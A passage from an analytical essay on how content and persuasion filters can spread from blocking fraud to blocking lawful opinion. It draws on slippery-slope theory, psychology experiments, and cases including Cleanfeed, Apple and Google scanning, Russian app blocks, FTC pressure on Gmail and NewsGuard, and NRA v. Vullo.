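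Language models can tell Republican text from Democratic text. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) looked for party differences in one model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. It found a single direction in these activations that correctly ranked random pairs of texts, one from each party, 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing this component while the model was writing systematically shifted its output. A model could therefore take party into account even if its written rules never mentioned it, and someone with access to its internals could adjust how much. The experiment did not test what the model would block.

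The same caution applies to *Beyond Western Politics* (2025), which analysed 5,280 responses from six leading models to test which qualities they associated with political parties and figures. It classed more than 91% of each model's responses as partisan, and neutral, natural-sounding questions produced more bias than questions designed to provoke it. But a model that attaches flattering words to one party might still recognise a false deadline in that party's emails.

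None of these studies tested whether a model flags the same manipulative appeal, or the same misinformation, more often when it comes from one party than from another. Iqbal and colleagues could not make rival candidates send identical emails in 2020, but anyone can now give a language model the same appeal twice with the party names swapped. If the appeal relies on guilt or false urgency, the model should judge both versions the same way. Factual claims are harder to test this way, because a true statement about one senator's voting record may be false about another's, and a filter that checks facts should then give different answers.

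## How filters spread from fraud to lawful opinion

In the disputes over campaign email, Gmail's filter was still being used to catch spam. A filter can also come to block political speech because its operator, or someone with power over the operator, expands what it blocks. This mission creep can happen without anyone proposing to censor opinion, as long as each new rule seems reasonable compared with the one before it.

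Suppose a filter blocks messages from fraudsters who pretend to be a bank. The operator then extends it to block false rumours that a real bank is about to fail, because savers who panic lose money too. Reviewers can rarely check such a rumour in time, so the operator blocks any message urging people to withdraw their savings from a named bank. The filter now also blocks well-founded warnings about banks in trouble. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* argues that slippery slopes in law and policy are first of all slopes of arguments, because actions in those fields usually need a justification. Here, the operator can justify every rule with the same argument, that it protects savers from losing money.

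### Why a rule set tends to grow

An operator spends most of its money before the filter blocks anything, on gaining access to people's messages, building a classifier, hiring reviewers and persuading users to install the product. Adding a new category after that is cheap, and with a language model it may take only a paragraph of instructions. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh used a hypothetical vote on police cameras to show how lower costs can change a political outcome. In his example, 20% of voters want no street cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. Three in ten of the people who like either kind of camera would still vote no because of the expense.

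| Proposal | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Cameras with face recognition, starting from nothing | 42% |
| Cameras without face recognition, starting from nothing | 56% |
| Face recognition, once the cameras are up | 60% |

Voters would reject cameras with face recognition if someone proposed both at the start, but they end up with both by accepting the cameras first and face recognition later, without changing their minds about privacy. The people who wanted only the cameras have helped bring about the result they opposed. A company that runs a filter doesn't need a vote to add a new category, so the cost of adding one may be the main thing holding it back.

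Courts and ministries can also more easily order a company to use technology it already has. In 2016 Apple resisted an American court order to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, arguing partly that it would have to write new software. The FBI got into the phone another way, and the courts never settled whether Apple had to comply. A company that already scans messages for one thing can't easily argue that scanning for another is impossible or too burdensome.

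Operators tend to hear more about the harm they let through than about the speech they block. A fraud victim knows what happened and may go to a newspaper, while the user of a blocking filter rarely learns that a message is missing. This imbalance can lead operators to set much lower thresholds for blocking. The operator in the earlier example had a best threshold of 90% because a wrongful block did nine times as much harm as a missed manipulation. If it takes the blame for all the manipulation it delivers but only a tenth of the harm from wrongful blocks, the threshold that best serves its own interests falls to 47%.

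Laws can give companies more reason to block messages. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, allows fines of more than A$50 million for companies that do too little about scams, and protects them from lawsuits for a time if they block a suspected scam in good faith. There are good reasons for both provisions, but together they make blocking the safer choice. Political pressure can also lead companies to loosen their filters. Google offered campaigns a way around its spam filter after Republicans complained. Senders without a political party behind them are less likely to get such a concession.

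Vague categories such as "misleading financial content" are easier to stretch than fairly precise ones such as "impersonating a bank". Reviewers also need rules they can apply quickly. Volokh, in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, points out that a rule may not last if it depends on the detailed facts of each case, because such decisions take effort and people make mistakes. This is why the operator in the bank example went from blocking false rumours to blocking all warnings. The same difficulty can also loosen a rule. In Volokh's example, the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abandoning the free speech exception that lets governments ban obscene material, partly because the test was so hard to apply.

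### How reviewers' standards move

People who apply a category may widen it without noticing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, the researchers then gradually reduced this share to 6%. By the end, these participants were calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants whose mix of colours stayed the same kept the same standard.

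The researchers ran six more experiments to see what would stop the effect and whether it applied to harder judgements.

| What the researchers did | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Warned them that blue dots would become rarer | Still widened "blue" |
| Asked them to stay consistent | Still widened it |
| Also offered $10 to the five most consistent | Widened it less, but still clearly |
| Cut the share of blue dots suddenly | Widened it about as much as with a gradual cut |
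| Raised the share from 6% to 50% | Narrowed it |
| Made threatening faces rarer | Judged more of the remaining faces to be threats |
| Made unethical research proposals rarer | Rejected more of the ambiguous proposals |

The experiment with research proposals most closely resembles a filter's work. Participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 proposals. A successful filter creates similar conditions for its reviewers. As it drives out crude scams, they see mostly milder messages, and the worst of those may begin to look like fraud. The opposite could also happen, since a flood of crude scams written by AI might make reviewers more tolerant of subtle manipulation.

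These experiments were small, with 21 to 91 people in those that used dots, and other research has found the reverse effect. *How one block of trials influences the next* gives the example of breast screening, where perhaps one image in 200 shows cancer. The classic finding is that people searching for something so rare miss more of it and usually raise fewer false alarms. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both effects are reliable, and which one appears can depend on whether people are told after each decision if they were right. People tend to widen the category without that feedback and become more cautious with it.

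This suggests that the risk is greater for manipulation than for fraud. A reviewer who approves a scam may later learn that someone lost money, but nobody can tell a reviewer for certain whether a charity's photograph was manipulative. A language model that judges each message separately has no recent cases to compare it with, so its standard shouldn't shift this way by itself, but it will if the operator keeps retraining the model on labels from people whose standards have shifted.

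Concepts also change over decades. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes an analysis of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, which found that some terms for harm had broadened. Researchers came to use "addiction" less for drugs and more for behaviour such as gaming. That may reflect better understanding, and Levari and colleagues took no position on whether wider concepts are good or bad. But a filter that follows expert usage will block more over time, even if nobody rewrites its policy.

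### When a slippery-slope argument is sound

All this makes mission creep possible, but it doesn't show that it will happen to any particular filter. A slippery slope argument is a fallacy if it claims only that a small step resembles a large one. Volokh defines a slippery slope as a case where decision A, which you may like, materially increases the probability that other people will later make decision B, which you oppose. A can do this without leading logically to B. A clear line between the two isn't enough to rule out a slippery slope, because other people will decide later whether to stop there.

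A sound argument therefore has to show who would take the next step and what the first step changes for them. Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power a measure gives the government, and what each makes easier. For a persuasion filter, the questions are whether it already reads whole messages, whether it can report what it finds, whether the operator can change its rules remotely, and who can give the operator orders.

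The argument fails if B is just as likely without A. For instance, a fraud filter adds little to the power of a government that can already block any website. The argument may also fail if enough people firmly prefer the middle position. In another of Volokh's examples, 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want cameras only and 30% want cameras with face recognition. Both 30% groups prefer cameras only to the opposite extreme. The 40% can then vote with those who want face recognition to install the cameras, and with those who want no cameras to reject face recognition.

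Volokh doesn't think these risks should always settle the question, since many useful laws carry some risk. People also lose out when fear of B stops them from adopting an A that most of them want. He suggests making B harder in advance, for example through a constitutional right or by deliberately buying cameras that don't work with face recognition software. The designers of a filter can do something similar by giving it no way to report what it finds.

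### Cleanfeed, from child abuse images to pirated films

In 2004 the telecoms company BT introduced Cleanfeed, a system that used a list from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to block web pages containing child sexual abuse images. Few filters have had a more widely accepted purpose. But as the Irish law lecturer TJ McIntyre recalled in the blog post *Newzbin2* (2011), it was already obvious that copyright holders might want to use the system. BT said at the time that it "would simply cancel the project" if the pressure to extend it became too great. It also thought that copyright holders were unlikely to choose BT as the company to sue.

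Six Hollywood studios wanted BT to block Newzbin2, a site that infringed their copyrights on a large scale. Its unknown operators had moved offshore, beyond the reach of the courts. According to a film industry representative whom McIntyre quoted, the studios chose BT because it was the largest provider and already had the technology. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) reproduces their draft order, under which BT would have to block the site's addresses and could comply by using Cleanfeed.

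Mr Justice Arnold granted the injunction in *Twentieth Century Fox v British Telecommunications* in July 2011. He reasoned that the order "merely requires BT to implement an existing technical solution", which BT already used for another purpose. BT accepted that this was feasible and did not suggest that the cost was excessive. McIntyre argued that without Cleanfeed, BT might have been able to object that its obligations were unclear and that the law gave no clear basis for making it build a blocking system. SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) reported that the final order in October named Cleanfeed. By then BT could hardly carry out its old threat to cancel the system, because that would have made child abuse images easier to reach.

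The judge also agreed that the order would be justified even if it stopped only a minority of BT's users from reaching the site, as the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper pointed out.

In 2014 the High Court extended blocking orders to sites that sold counterfeit goods. The internet providers objected that it was disproportionate to make them pay for blocking sites that few people visited, as ISPreview's *Broadband ISPs Win UK Court Battle Over Website Blocking Costs* (2018) recounts. They lost in the Court of Appeal in 2016, but in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the rights-holders must cover the providers' reasonable costs because the providers were legally innocent, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) explains.

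That ruling restored some of the cost that can keep a measure from spreading to new uses. The campaign group Open Rights Group said in *Victory on Supreme Court web blocking judgement* that it had feared rights-holders would request increasingly trivial blocks with little justification without that cost. But the ruling also found a basis for blocking orders in English law that didn't depend on EU directives. The law firm Bird & Bird thought this might encourage other kinds of claimant to seek them, according to its article *Supreme Court rules costs of website blocking orders do not have to be paid by ISPs* (2018).

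All these orders came from judges and concerned unlawful activity. British providers began to block news and opinion in 2022. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the government used sanctions law to make them block the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik. Years of practice must have made this easier, but the European Union did much the same that spring, so Britain would probably have done it without Cleanfeed. The Internet Watch Foundation's list, which the blocking technology was meant for, still covers only child sexual abuse.

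### Apple's photo scanning and Google's scam calls

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a database of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. If an account reached about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review them and report confirmed cases. Apple tried to rule out other uses. The database would contain only images that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied, and Apple promised to refuse government requests to add anything else. Users could also avoid the scan by not backing up their photos to iCloud.

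In *Bugs in our Pockets*, fourteen security experts argued that these limits would not hold (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Only policy, they wrote, kept the scan from looking for whatever else governments might want to find, and a software update could extend it to text, voice and video. They expected courts to order the blocking of intimate images shared without consent, and then copyright owners to sue. They already had examples in the European Union's plans for scanning, which included terrorism and organised crime, and in a British bill that would have required companies to block some legal speech.

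This is a strong argument by Volokh's standard because it identifies who would take the next step and what the first step would give them. Cleanfeed had also made the prediction about copyright more believable. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, and the following year it used much the same argument when a child-safety group pressed it to start scanning. Apple never released the system, so nobody can check what would have happened.

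Google met similar objections in May 2024, when it previewed the feature that warns people of likely scams during phone calls. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, said it was a short step from detecting scams to detecting patterns associated with seeking reproductive care or with whistleblowing by tech workers. *More on Google listening to phone calls*, a post on the Privacy Forum mailing list, warned that governments and courts could order Google to listen for a word such as "abortion" and notify them when someone said it.

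The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had lobbied against Apple's plan, defended Google's call scanning in *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024). He called the main objection a slippery slope fallacy. He argued that Apple had designed its system from the start to report users, whereas Google's worked entirely on the phone and was not designed to send anything about a conversation to anyone. He added that Apple Mail had for decades scanned email for spam on people's own devices. He found the worry about later misuse "somewhat reasonable", but wanted concrete evidence that Google or anyone else planned it.

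Abelson and colleagues drew a similar distinction three years earlier, writing that antivirus software and ad blockers protect the user, while the kind of scanning Apple proposed acts against the user. Google's scam detection belongs with the antivirus software. To make it a surveillance tool, Google would have to add a means of reporting and defend that in public, so the design has some of the same benefit as Volokh's incompatible cameras. Kobeissi's demand for evidence of a plan is too strict, though, because nobody at BT was planning in 2004 to block pirated films, as it later did.

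Both sides were thinking mainly about surveillance, but a persuasion filter can do harm without it. The operator could add a warning that a caller "may be giving misleading medical advice" by including a new model in the next update, and the phone wouldn't have to report anything. Processing calls on the phone protects users' privacy but does little to limit what the operator can warn them about.

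The feature has stayed close to its purpose so far. The privacy terms Google (2024) set out at the launch that November still apply, and the feature is now on Pixel phones in 12 countries. Google's separate scam detection for text messages now covers more than 20 countries. On the company's newest phones, it also looks for fake job offers and "romance baiting", in which a fraudster builds a long relationship with someone before proposing a false investment. Google says these schemes rely on gradual manipulation and lack the usual warning signs. Its definition of a scam has therefore moved some way towards manipulation in general, although each addition still involves a fraudster who wants something, usually money.

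### Drift and pretext in national anti-fraud campaigns

When a government extends an anti-fraud measure beyond fraud, an honest purpose may have widened over time, or fraud may have been a pretext for a power the government wanted from the start. One can often tell which from what the government had done before, whether the measure fits the fraud, and whether other services with similar fraud problems get the same treatment.

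China's police launched the National Anti-Fraud Centre app in March 2021. It warns of suspicious calls, texts and software, and local officials often pressed residents to install it. That September the Financial Times reported that police were using the app, by then on more than 200 million phones, to identify and question people who had looked at foreign financial news sites. One user said that after he visited Bloomberg's site, officers contacted him and asked whether he had contacts abroad. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, rejected the report.

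The evidence comes from a handful of people and fits more than one explanation. Fake foreign investment sites are a common scam in China, and a crude rule against foreign financial sites could catch Bloomberg by mistake. Even the question about foreign contacts might make sense, since many of the fraudsters work from abroad. But China had blocked Bloomberg's site since 2012 and did not need an anti-fraud app for that. The app could also identify people who got round the block, and a call from the police would probably discourage most readers far more than a page that fails to load.

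Russia is a clearer case. In August 2025 its communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, restricted voice and video calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, saying that criminals used them to deceive people, extort money and recruit saboteurs. Fraud was a real problem, with the central bank counting 27.5 billion roubles stolen from bank customers in 2024. Text messages still worked, so at first the restriction fitted its stated purpose fairly well.

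Limits on other data followed, and in February 2026 the authorities confirmed their decision to block WhatsApp, according to Antipov's list of services blocked in Russia, *Какие популярные сайты, социальные сети и сервисы заблокированы в России*. WhatsApp was still blocked as of late November 2026. Telegram was blocked less uniformly, with some mobile and internet operators blocking its connections. Roskomnadzor had confirmed that it was restricting the app in stages, and the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a research project that measures internet blocking, had detected blocks.

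Many Russians have kept using WhatsApp and Telegram. BFM.ru's *Российская аудитория WhatsApp начала расти в этом году впервые после начала блокировки* (2026) reported in October that WhatsApp had a third fewer users than before the restrictions but had been growing since July, and that Telegram's audience had grown by 26% in a year. Presumably many of them use virtual private networks, which route traffic around a block. Governments often respond to such evasion with further restrictions. Volokh calls this an "enforcement need" slope, in which people who had doubts about a law may still dislike seeing others ignore it.

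Fraud looks largely like a pretext here. Russia had blocked Signal in August 2024 and Viber that December, before it limited calls on WhatsApp and Telegram. While restricting foreign messaging apps, the government promoted a state-backed rival called Max and required sellers to preinstall it on new phones from September 2025. Its accusations have also moved on from fraud. In July 2026 the FSB, Russia's security service, charged Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in absentia with aiding terrorist activity, according to Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026). *Wielki rosyjski firewall* (2025), published by the Warsaw research institute OSW before the WhatsApp block, describes the campaign as the Kremlin's attempt at a final reckoning with the free internet.

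Reversing a block can be harder than imposing it. In April 2026 the social network Bluesky appeared on Russia's register of restricted sites. Two days later the authorities decided to lift the restriction, but Antipov notes that OONI continued to detect blocking on Russian networks.

Democracies have also had disputes over blocking apps to stop fraud. In December 2025 Taiwan's interior ministry ordered a one-year block on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app also known as RedNote, with about 3 million users on the island. The ministry linked the app to 1,706 fraud cases since 2024, with losses of about NT$248 million (roughly US$8 million), and said the company had ignored its requests to cooperate. The opposition Kuomintang called the block censorship, and critics pointed out that Facebook carried far more scams. The ministry replied that Facebook's owner, Meta, had complied with Taiwan's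 anti-fraud law, while Xiaohongshu's owner had not.

That is a reasonable answer if the law exists to make platforms cooperate. But Taiwanese officials had long worried about Chinese political influence through the app and had already banned it from government devices. The fraud losses were less than US$3 per user over about two years, and the block covered everything on the app, including travel tips and political posts. The fraud was real, but Taiwan would probably have treated an uncooperative app from a friendly country more gently.

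In India, opponents stopped the first step, a mandatory anti-fraud app. On 28 November 2025 the telecoms department ordered phone makers to preinstall Sanchar Saathi, a government app for reporting fraud and tracing stolen phones, on all new phones within 90 days. Phone makers also had to ensure that users could not disable its functions. After Reuters reported the order, opposition politicians and privacy groups objected, and Apple prepared to refuse. The minister said that people could delete the app, and on 3 December the government withdrew the order, saying that enough people were installing the app voluntarily.

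Critics of Sanchar Saathi objected that the government would have a permanent app on hundreds of millions of phones, and that a later government could add whatever it liked to it. This was Volokh's argument about cost, and enough people accepted it in time to stop the plan. If the app would have prevented many thefts and done no harm, India may also have suffered the loss Volokh describes, by giving up a useful measure for fear of what might follow. The case does not show a filter spreading to opinion, because the app does not judge the content of messages.

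### Filters that stayed narrow

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often mission creep happens, because a filter that keeps blocking the same scams for twenty years makes no news. Since the 2000s, Google's Safe Browsing, one of the largest filters, has supplied lists of dangerous sites that Chrome, Firefox and Safari use to warn people about phishing and malware. Google has expanded the service to cover unwanted software and deceptive download buttons, but not news or opinion. Email spam filters have a similar record, despite disputes over campaign mail.

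Singapore's ScamShield, like China's app, is backed by the police. It checks calls and texts from unknown numbers against records of known scams, and it has remained an anti-scam tool since 2020. Government restraint may have little to do with this. A separate 2019 law lets ministers order people to correct or remove online statements, so the government doesn't need ScamShield for that.

These filters share features that would slow mission creep. They target harms that someone can usually verify, such as a stolen password or an empty bank account, so reviewers find out when they are wrong. Most of the filters also make their mistakes visible. If Safe Browsing wrongly lists a site, the owner soon notices and can ask Google for a review. If Google listed a newspaper, millions of readers would see the browser's warning.

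A persuasion filter that only warned about fraud could have all these protections. One that hid manipulative messages would have few of them, because people disagree about what counts as manipulation and users wouldn't see what was missing. Its category would also include much lawful political speech from the start, so it could block opinion without any expansion of its original purpose.

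## How governments can press private operators

A government can run a filter itself, as China's police do with their anti-fraud app. It can also press a private company to change its filter's rules to hide lawful opinion, and users may never learn that an official was involved.

### The price of silence

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models when a government can afford to pay a free press to stay silent. Suppose every news outlet has proof that the government is bad, and voters will remove it if even one outlet publishes that proof. The government privately offers each outlet a payment to suppress the story. Outlets that publish share the extra audience equally.

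If five outlets all published, each would earn only a fifth of what the story is worth, so a fifth might seem enough to buy each of them. It isn't, because an outlet that expects the other four to keep quiet could publish alone and take the whole audience. The government must therefore pay every outlet what it would earn by breaking the story alone. It can afford to silence them all if

n ≤ r / (τ × a)

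Here n is the number of outlets, r is what staying in office is worth to the government, a is what an outlet would earn by breaking the story alone, and τ is what the government must spend to give an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit.

Suppose the story would bring a lone publisher $100 million, and the government can make payments at no extra cost, so τ is 1. Silencing each outlet costs $100 million, so silencing five costs $500 million. A government that values staying in office at $300 million would buy off up to three outlets, but would give up if there were a fourth.

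In Besley and Prat's model, a government can pay an outlet in cash or through regulation that benefits another company with the same owner. Until 2003 the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and it could gain from limits on Asian car imports or subsidies for new cars. A government has more ways to reward an owner with many other businesses, which lowers τ. If anti-corruption laws raised τ to 2 in the example, the government could afford to silence one outlet but not two.

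Some evidence fits the model. Peru's intelligence chief under President Alberto Fujimori kept detailed records of his bribes, and he paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians. Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries and found that the head of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average where the top five newspapers held more than three-quarters of the market, against 5.3 years elsewhere. They warn against reading this as cause and effect. Some long-serving rulers may have created the concentration.

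### Why filters may be cheaper to silence

People notice when a newspaper breaks a big story, and some of them buy the paper. They seldom notice when their filter delivers a report that a rival's filter held back, so an operator gains little by delivering it. If a newspaper would gain $100 million from a story and each operator only $5 million, the government can silence five operators for $25 million, a quarter of what silencing one newspaper would cost.

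In the model, a government that buys four of five outlets achieves nothing, because the fifth informs every voter. Filters divide the audience, since each covers only its own users. An operator that screens messages for 60% of the population can hide a report from those people unless they hear about it some other way, so a government may gain a good deal by pressing only the largest company. If several operators use the same blocklist, the government may only have to press the list's maintainer.

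In Besley and Prat's model, the government also has to pay for silence, whereas a government that makes a threat pays only if it carries the threat out. Suppose officials hint at a $200 million fine and the operator thinks there is a 5% chance that they mean it. The operator's expected loss is $10 million, twice what it would gain by delivering the report. The government would spend very little to send the same hint to four more operators.

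A government's risk of exposure grows with the number of operators it threatens. If each operator has a 20% chance of going to a journalist or a court instead of complying, and they decide independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will do so. Competition between filter companies may therefore protect users mainly by making it harder for governments to keep their pressure secret.

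### Laws, purchases and export controls

Governments apply pressure most openly by passing laws. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban output that incites people to subvert state power. In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee turned such requirements into tests. A developer must prepare at least 500 questions its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The developer must also prepare at least 500 questions the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those.

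Because of the second test, developers can't pass the first by making their models refuse to discuss politics at all. Together, the two tests push developers towards models that discuss politics in approved ways. A persuasion filter built on such a model might carry over some of the model's judgements about which political messages are harmful.

The United States has used its power as a customer. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model.

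The two policies differ greatly in force. A Chinese developer that breaks the rules can lose the right to offer its service to the public, while an American developer that rejects the order's terms loses one customer, though a very large one. There is also a fair case for the order. Any buyer may specify what it wants, and the order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders. Taxpayers have good reason not to want government offices to use such a tool.

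But the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, and the government that wrote it also decides which models are neutral. Suppose an agency buys an email assistant with a persuasion filter. The vendor has an obvious reason to worry about its contract if the filter labels an attack on diversity programmes as fearmongering, but much less reason if it labels an appeal in favour of them as guilt-tripping. A vendor that sells one model to everybody may then adjust the filter for its private customers too.

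In June 2026 the American government used a stronger form of leverage over AI companies, export controls, as Lawfare described that October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. On 12 June the Commerce Department used the controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework for government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

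This shows how much leverage the government has, but it is not evidence of censorship. Still, a company that has lost its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to cooperate when an official asks for something smaller, such as a change in how its assistant sorts political mail. In Besley and Prat's terms, τ is close to zero, because lifting such a restriction is valuable to the company and the government gives up almost nothing by doing it.

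### A warning to Google about Gmail

A regulator can also apply pressure by threatening to investigate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection and competition law. On 28 August 2025 its chairman wrote to the head of Alphabet, Google's parent company, warning that Alphabet might be breaking the law if Gmail's spam filter blocked Republican messages and let similar Democratic ones through (Ferguson, 2025, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*).

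Ferguson argued that a partisan filter could both deceive consumers and treat them unfairly, because people expect to hear from the candidates they choose. Legally, a company deceives consumers if it makes a claim that matters to them and would probably mislead reasonable people. It treats them unfairly if it causes substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Ferguson wrote that any conduct inconsistent with the law "could lead to an FTC investigation and potential enforcement action".

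Google replied that its filters "apply equally" to all senders regardless of political ideology, TechRadar reported in *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*.

The FTC has a legitimate interest here. A company that told users its filter was neutral while secretly running it to help one party would be deceiving them, and they could hardly discover this for themselves. But Ferguson offered no tests of his own. He relied on press reports, complaints from Republican committees and the party's lawsuit against Google, which a lower court had dismissed. He also argued that the political preferences of Alphabet's employees made the reports more believable, but those preferences are weak evidence of how a spam filter works.

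The counts of campaign email showed that a filter can apply the same rule to both parties and still block more of one party's mail. If a regulator demanding neutrality treats such a gap as a sign of bias, Google's safest response is to block less mail from whichever party the regulator is defending. That would narrow the gap, but Google would no longer be applying the same rule to both parties.

On 15 September, 18 days after the letter, Google stopped using a blocklist that the New York Post said was wrongly flagging Republican fundraising emails. The dates fit two explanations. Google may have found the list unreliable, in which case the complaints helped it correct a mistake. It may also have wanted to avoid an investigation.

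### NewsGuard and its customers

NewsGuard sells ratings of how reliable news outlets are. Advertisers can use them to keep their ads off low-rated sites, so the ratings can work much like a shared blocklist. In November 2024, before he became chairman of the FTC, Ferguson wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. The following May, the FTC demanded records that NewsGuard says covered essentially all its work since its founding. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then asked the FTC to withdraw the demand in January 2026 and sued in February.

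By then the FTC had also approved a merger between two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, on terms that effectively prohibited Omnicom from using NewsGuard. In April 2026 it settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. These groups may no longer direct advertisers' money based on views about the truth of news reporting or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to. The FTC then dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying it no longer needed them.

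NewsGuard says that it rates outlets by transparent, apolitical criteria and that the FTC is punishing it for its journalism. The FTC replied in court that NewsGuard could not show any retaliation and had misrepresented Ferguson's remarks (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*). Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to order the FTC to stop because she found that NewsGuard had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. In October 2026, appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the FTC had done (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

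The FTC's competition argument is serious. If agencies that place much of the country's advertising all follow the same list, whoever maintains it, a newspaper with a low rating can lose advertising revenue from all of them at once and may have no practical way to correct a mistake. That risk would justify stopping agencies from agreeing to boycott an outlet. But the settlement appears to go further, because it restricts even an agency that decides on its own to favour outlets with good journalistic standards.

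The dispute also fits Besley and Prat's account of owners with other interests. NewsGuard, whose business is its ratings, went to court. Omnicom wanted approval for a merger and could give up one supplier at little cost, so the FTC could cut off part of NewsGuard's market without winning a case against it.

The courts have been tougher on a similar FTC investigation of Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media. A judge blocked the investigation in August 2025, and an appeals court kept the block in place that October, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

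### Where the courts draw the line

Officials from the other side of American politics had already tried to put pressure on a group through its business partners. The US Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that regulates insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, offered its members insurance, some of which broke state law by covering intentional crimes.

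According to the NRA, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018, two weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school. She told them she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. In April she sent insurers and banks letters on official stationery encouraging them to review their ties with the NRA.

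The justices held unanimously that these acts, if they took place as alleged, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials may condemn a group as forcefully as they like and try to persuade others to do the same, but may not do anything that people could reasonably understand as a threat to use government power to punish or suppress speech.

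To distinguish persuasion from coercion, lower courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the message mentioned adverse consequences, and whether the recipient took it as a threat. No single factor decides a case, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have found the distinction hard to make. The Supreme Court added that an offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. Vullo could enforce insurance law against the NRA's illegal insurance, but she could not use that power to suppress the NRA's advocacy.

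Sotomayor also gave a reason, taken from a group of legal scholars, why officials target intermediaries. An intermediary often cares less about the message than the speaker does, so it is less willing to anger a regulator. This describes a filter operator well, since a company that sorts billions of emails has little reason to risk a lawsuit over one of them, even if a newspaper might fight for its own report.

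Ferguson's letter to Google has several features that courts look for. He had the power to investigate, he mentioned enforcement, and the subject was political speech. But he was pressing Google to deliver messages, whereas Vullo allegedly wanted to weaken a speaker. That difference may matter less than it seems, because in *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided a month after the NRA's case, the Supreme Court indicated that social media companies exercise their own right to free speech when they choose which posts to show. It also rejected the idea that a government may override those choices to create a better political balance. It did not decide whether the same reasoning covers a spam filter.

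Despite its victory, the NRA received no damages from Vullo. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, the court granted her qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law (*NRA v. Vullo*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in February 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). An official who did the same thing today would find it harder to argue that the law was unclear.

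### Facebook and the claim that the virus was man-made

Government pressure, where it occurs, often takes the form of private requests, which are hard for outsiders to judge. Facebook's handling of claims about the origin of COVID-19 is a well-documented case. In an 8 February 2021 addition to its post *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), Facebook announced that it would remove more false claims about the disease, including the claim that the virus was man-made. Facebook said it had consulted the World Health Organization and other health bodies, and that they had "debunked" these claims, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made*.

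On 26 May, 107 days later, Facebook stopped removing the claim that the coronavirus was man-made, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin. According to Arab News' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling the coronavirus ‘man-made’*, President Joe Biden said the same day that American intelligence agencies were pursuing rival theories, possibly including a laboratory accident.

The published rule was narrower than the ban on the lab-leak theory that people often remember, since a virus can escape from a laboratory without anyone having made it. But a post saying that scientists had created the virus and then let it escape would have broken the rule, and reviewers working quickly may not always have distinguished claims that the virus escaped from claims that it was made.

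Facebook had treated an open question as settled and removed one side of it. It could have labelled the posts instead, so that readers still saw both the claim and the objection. Asking health experts was reasonable, and a persuasion filter's operator would probably do the same with medical claims. But a ban based on expert advice also suppresses the arguments that might later change the experts' minds.

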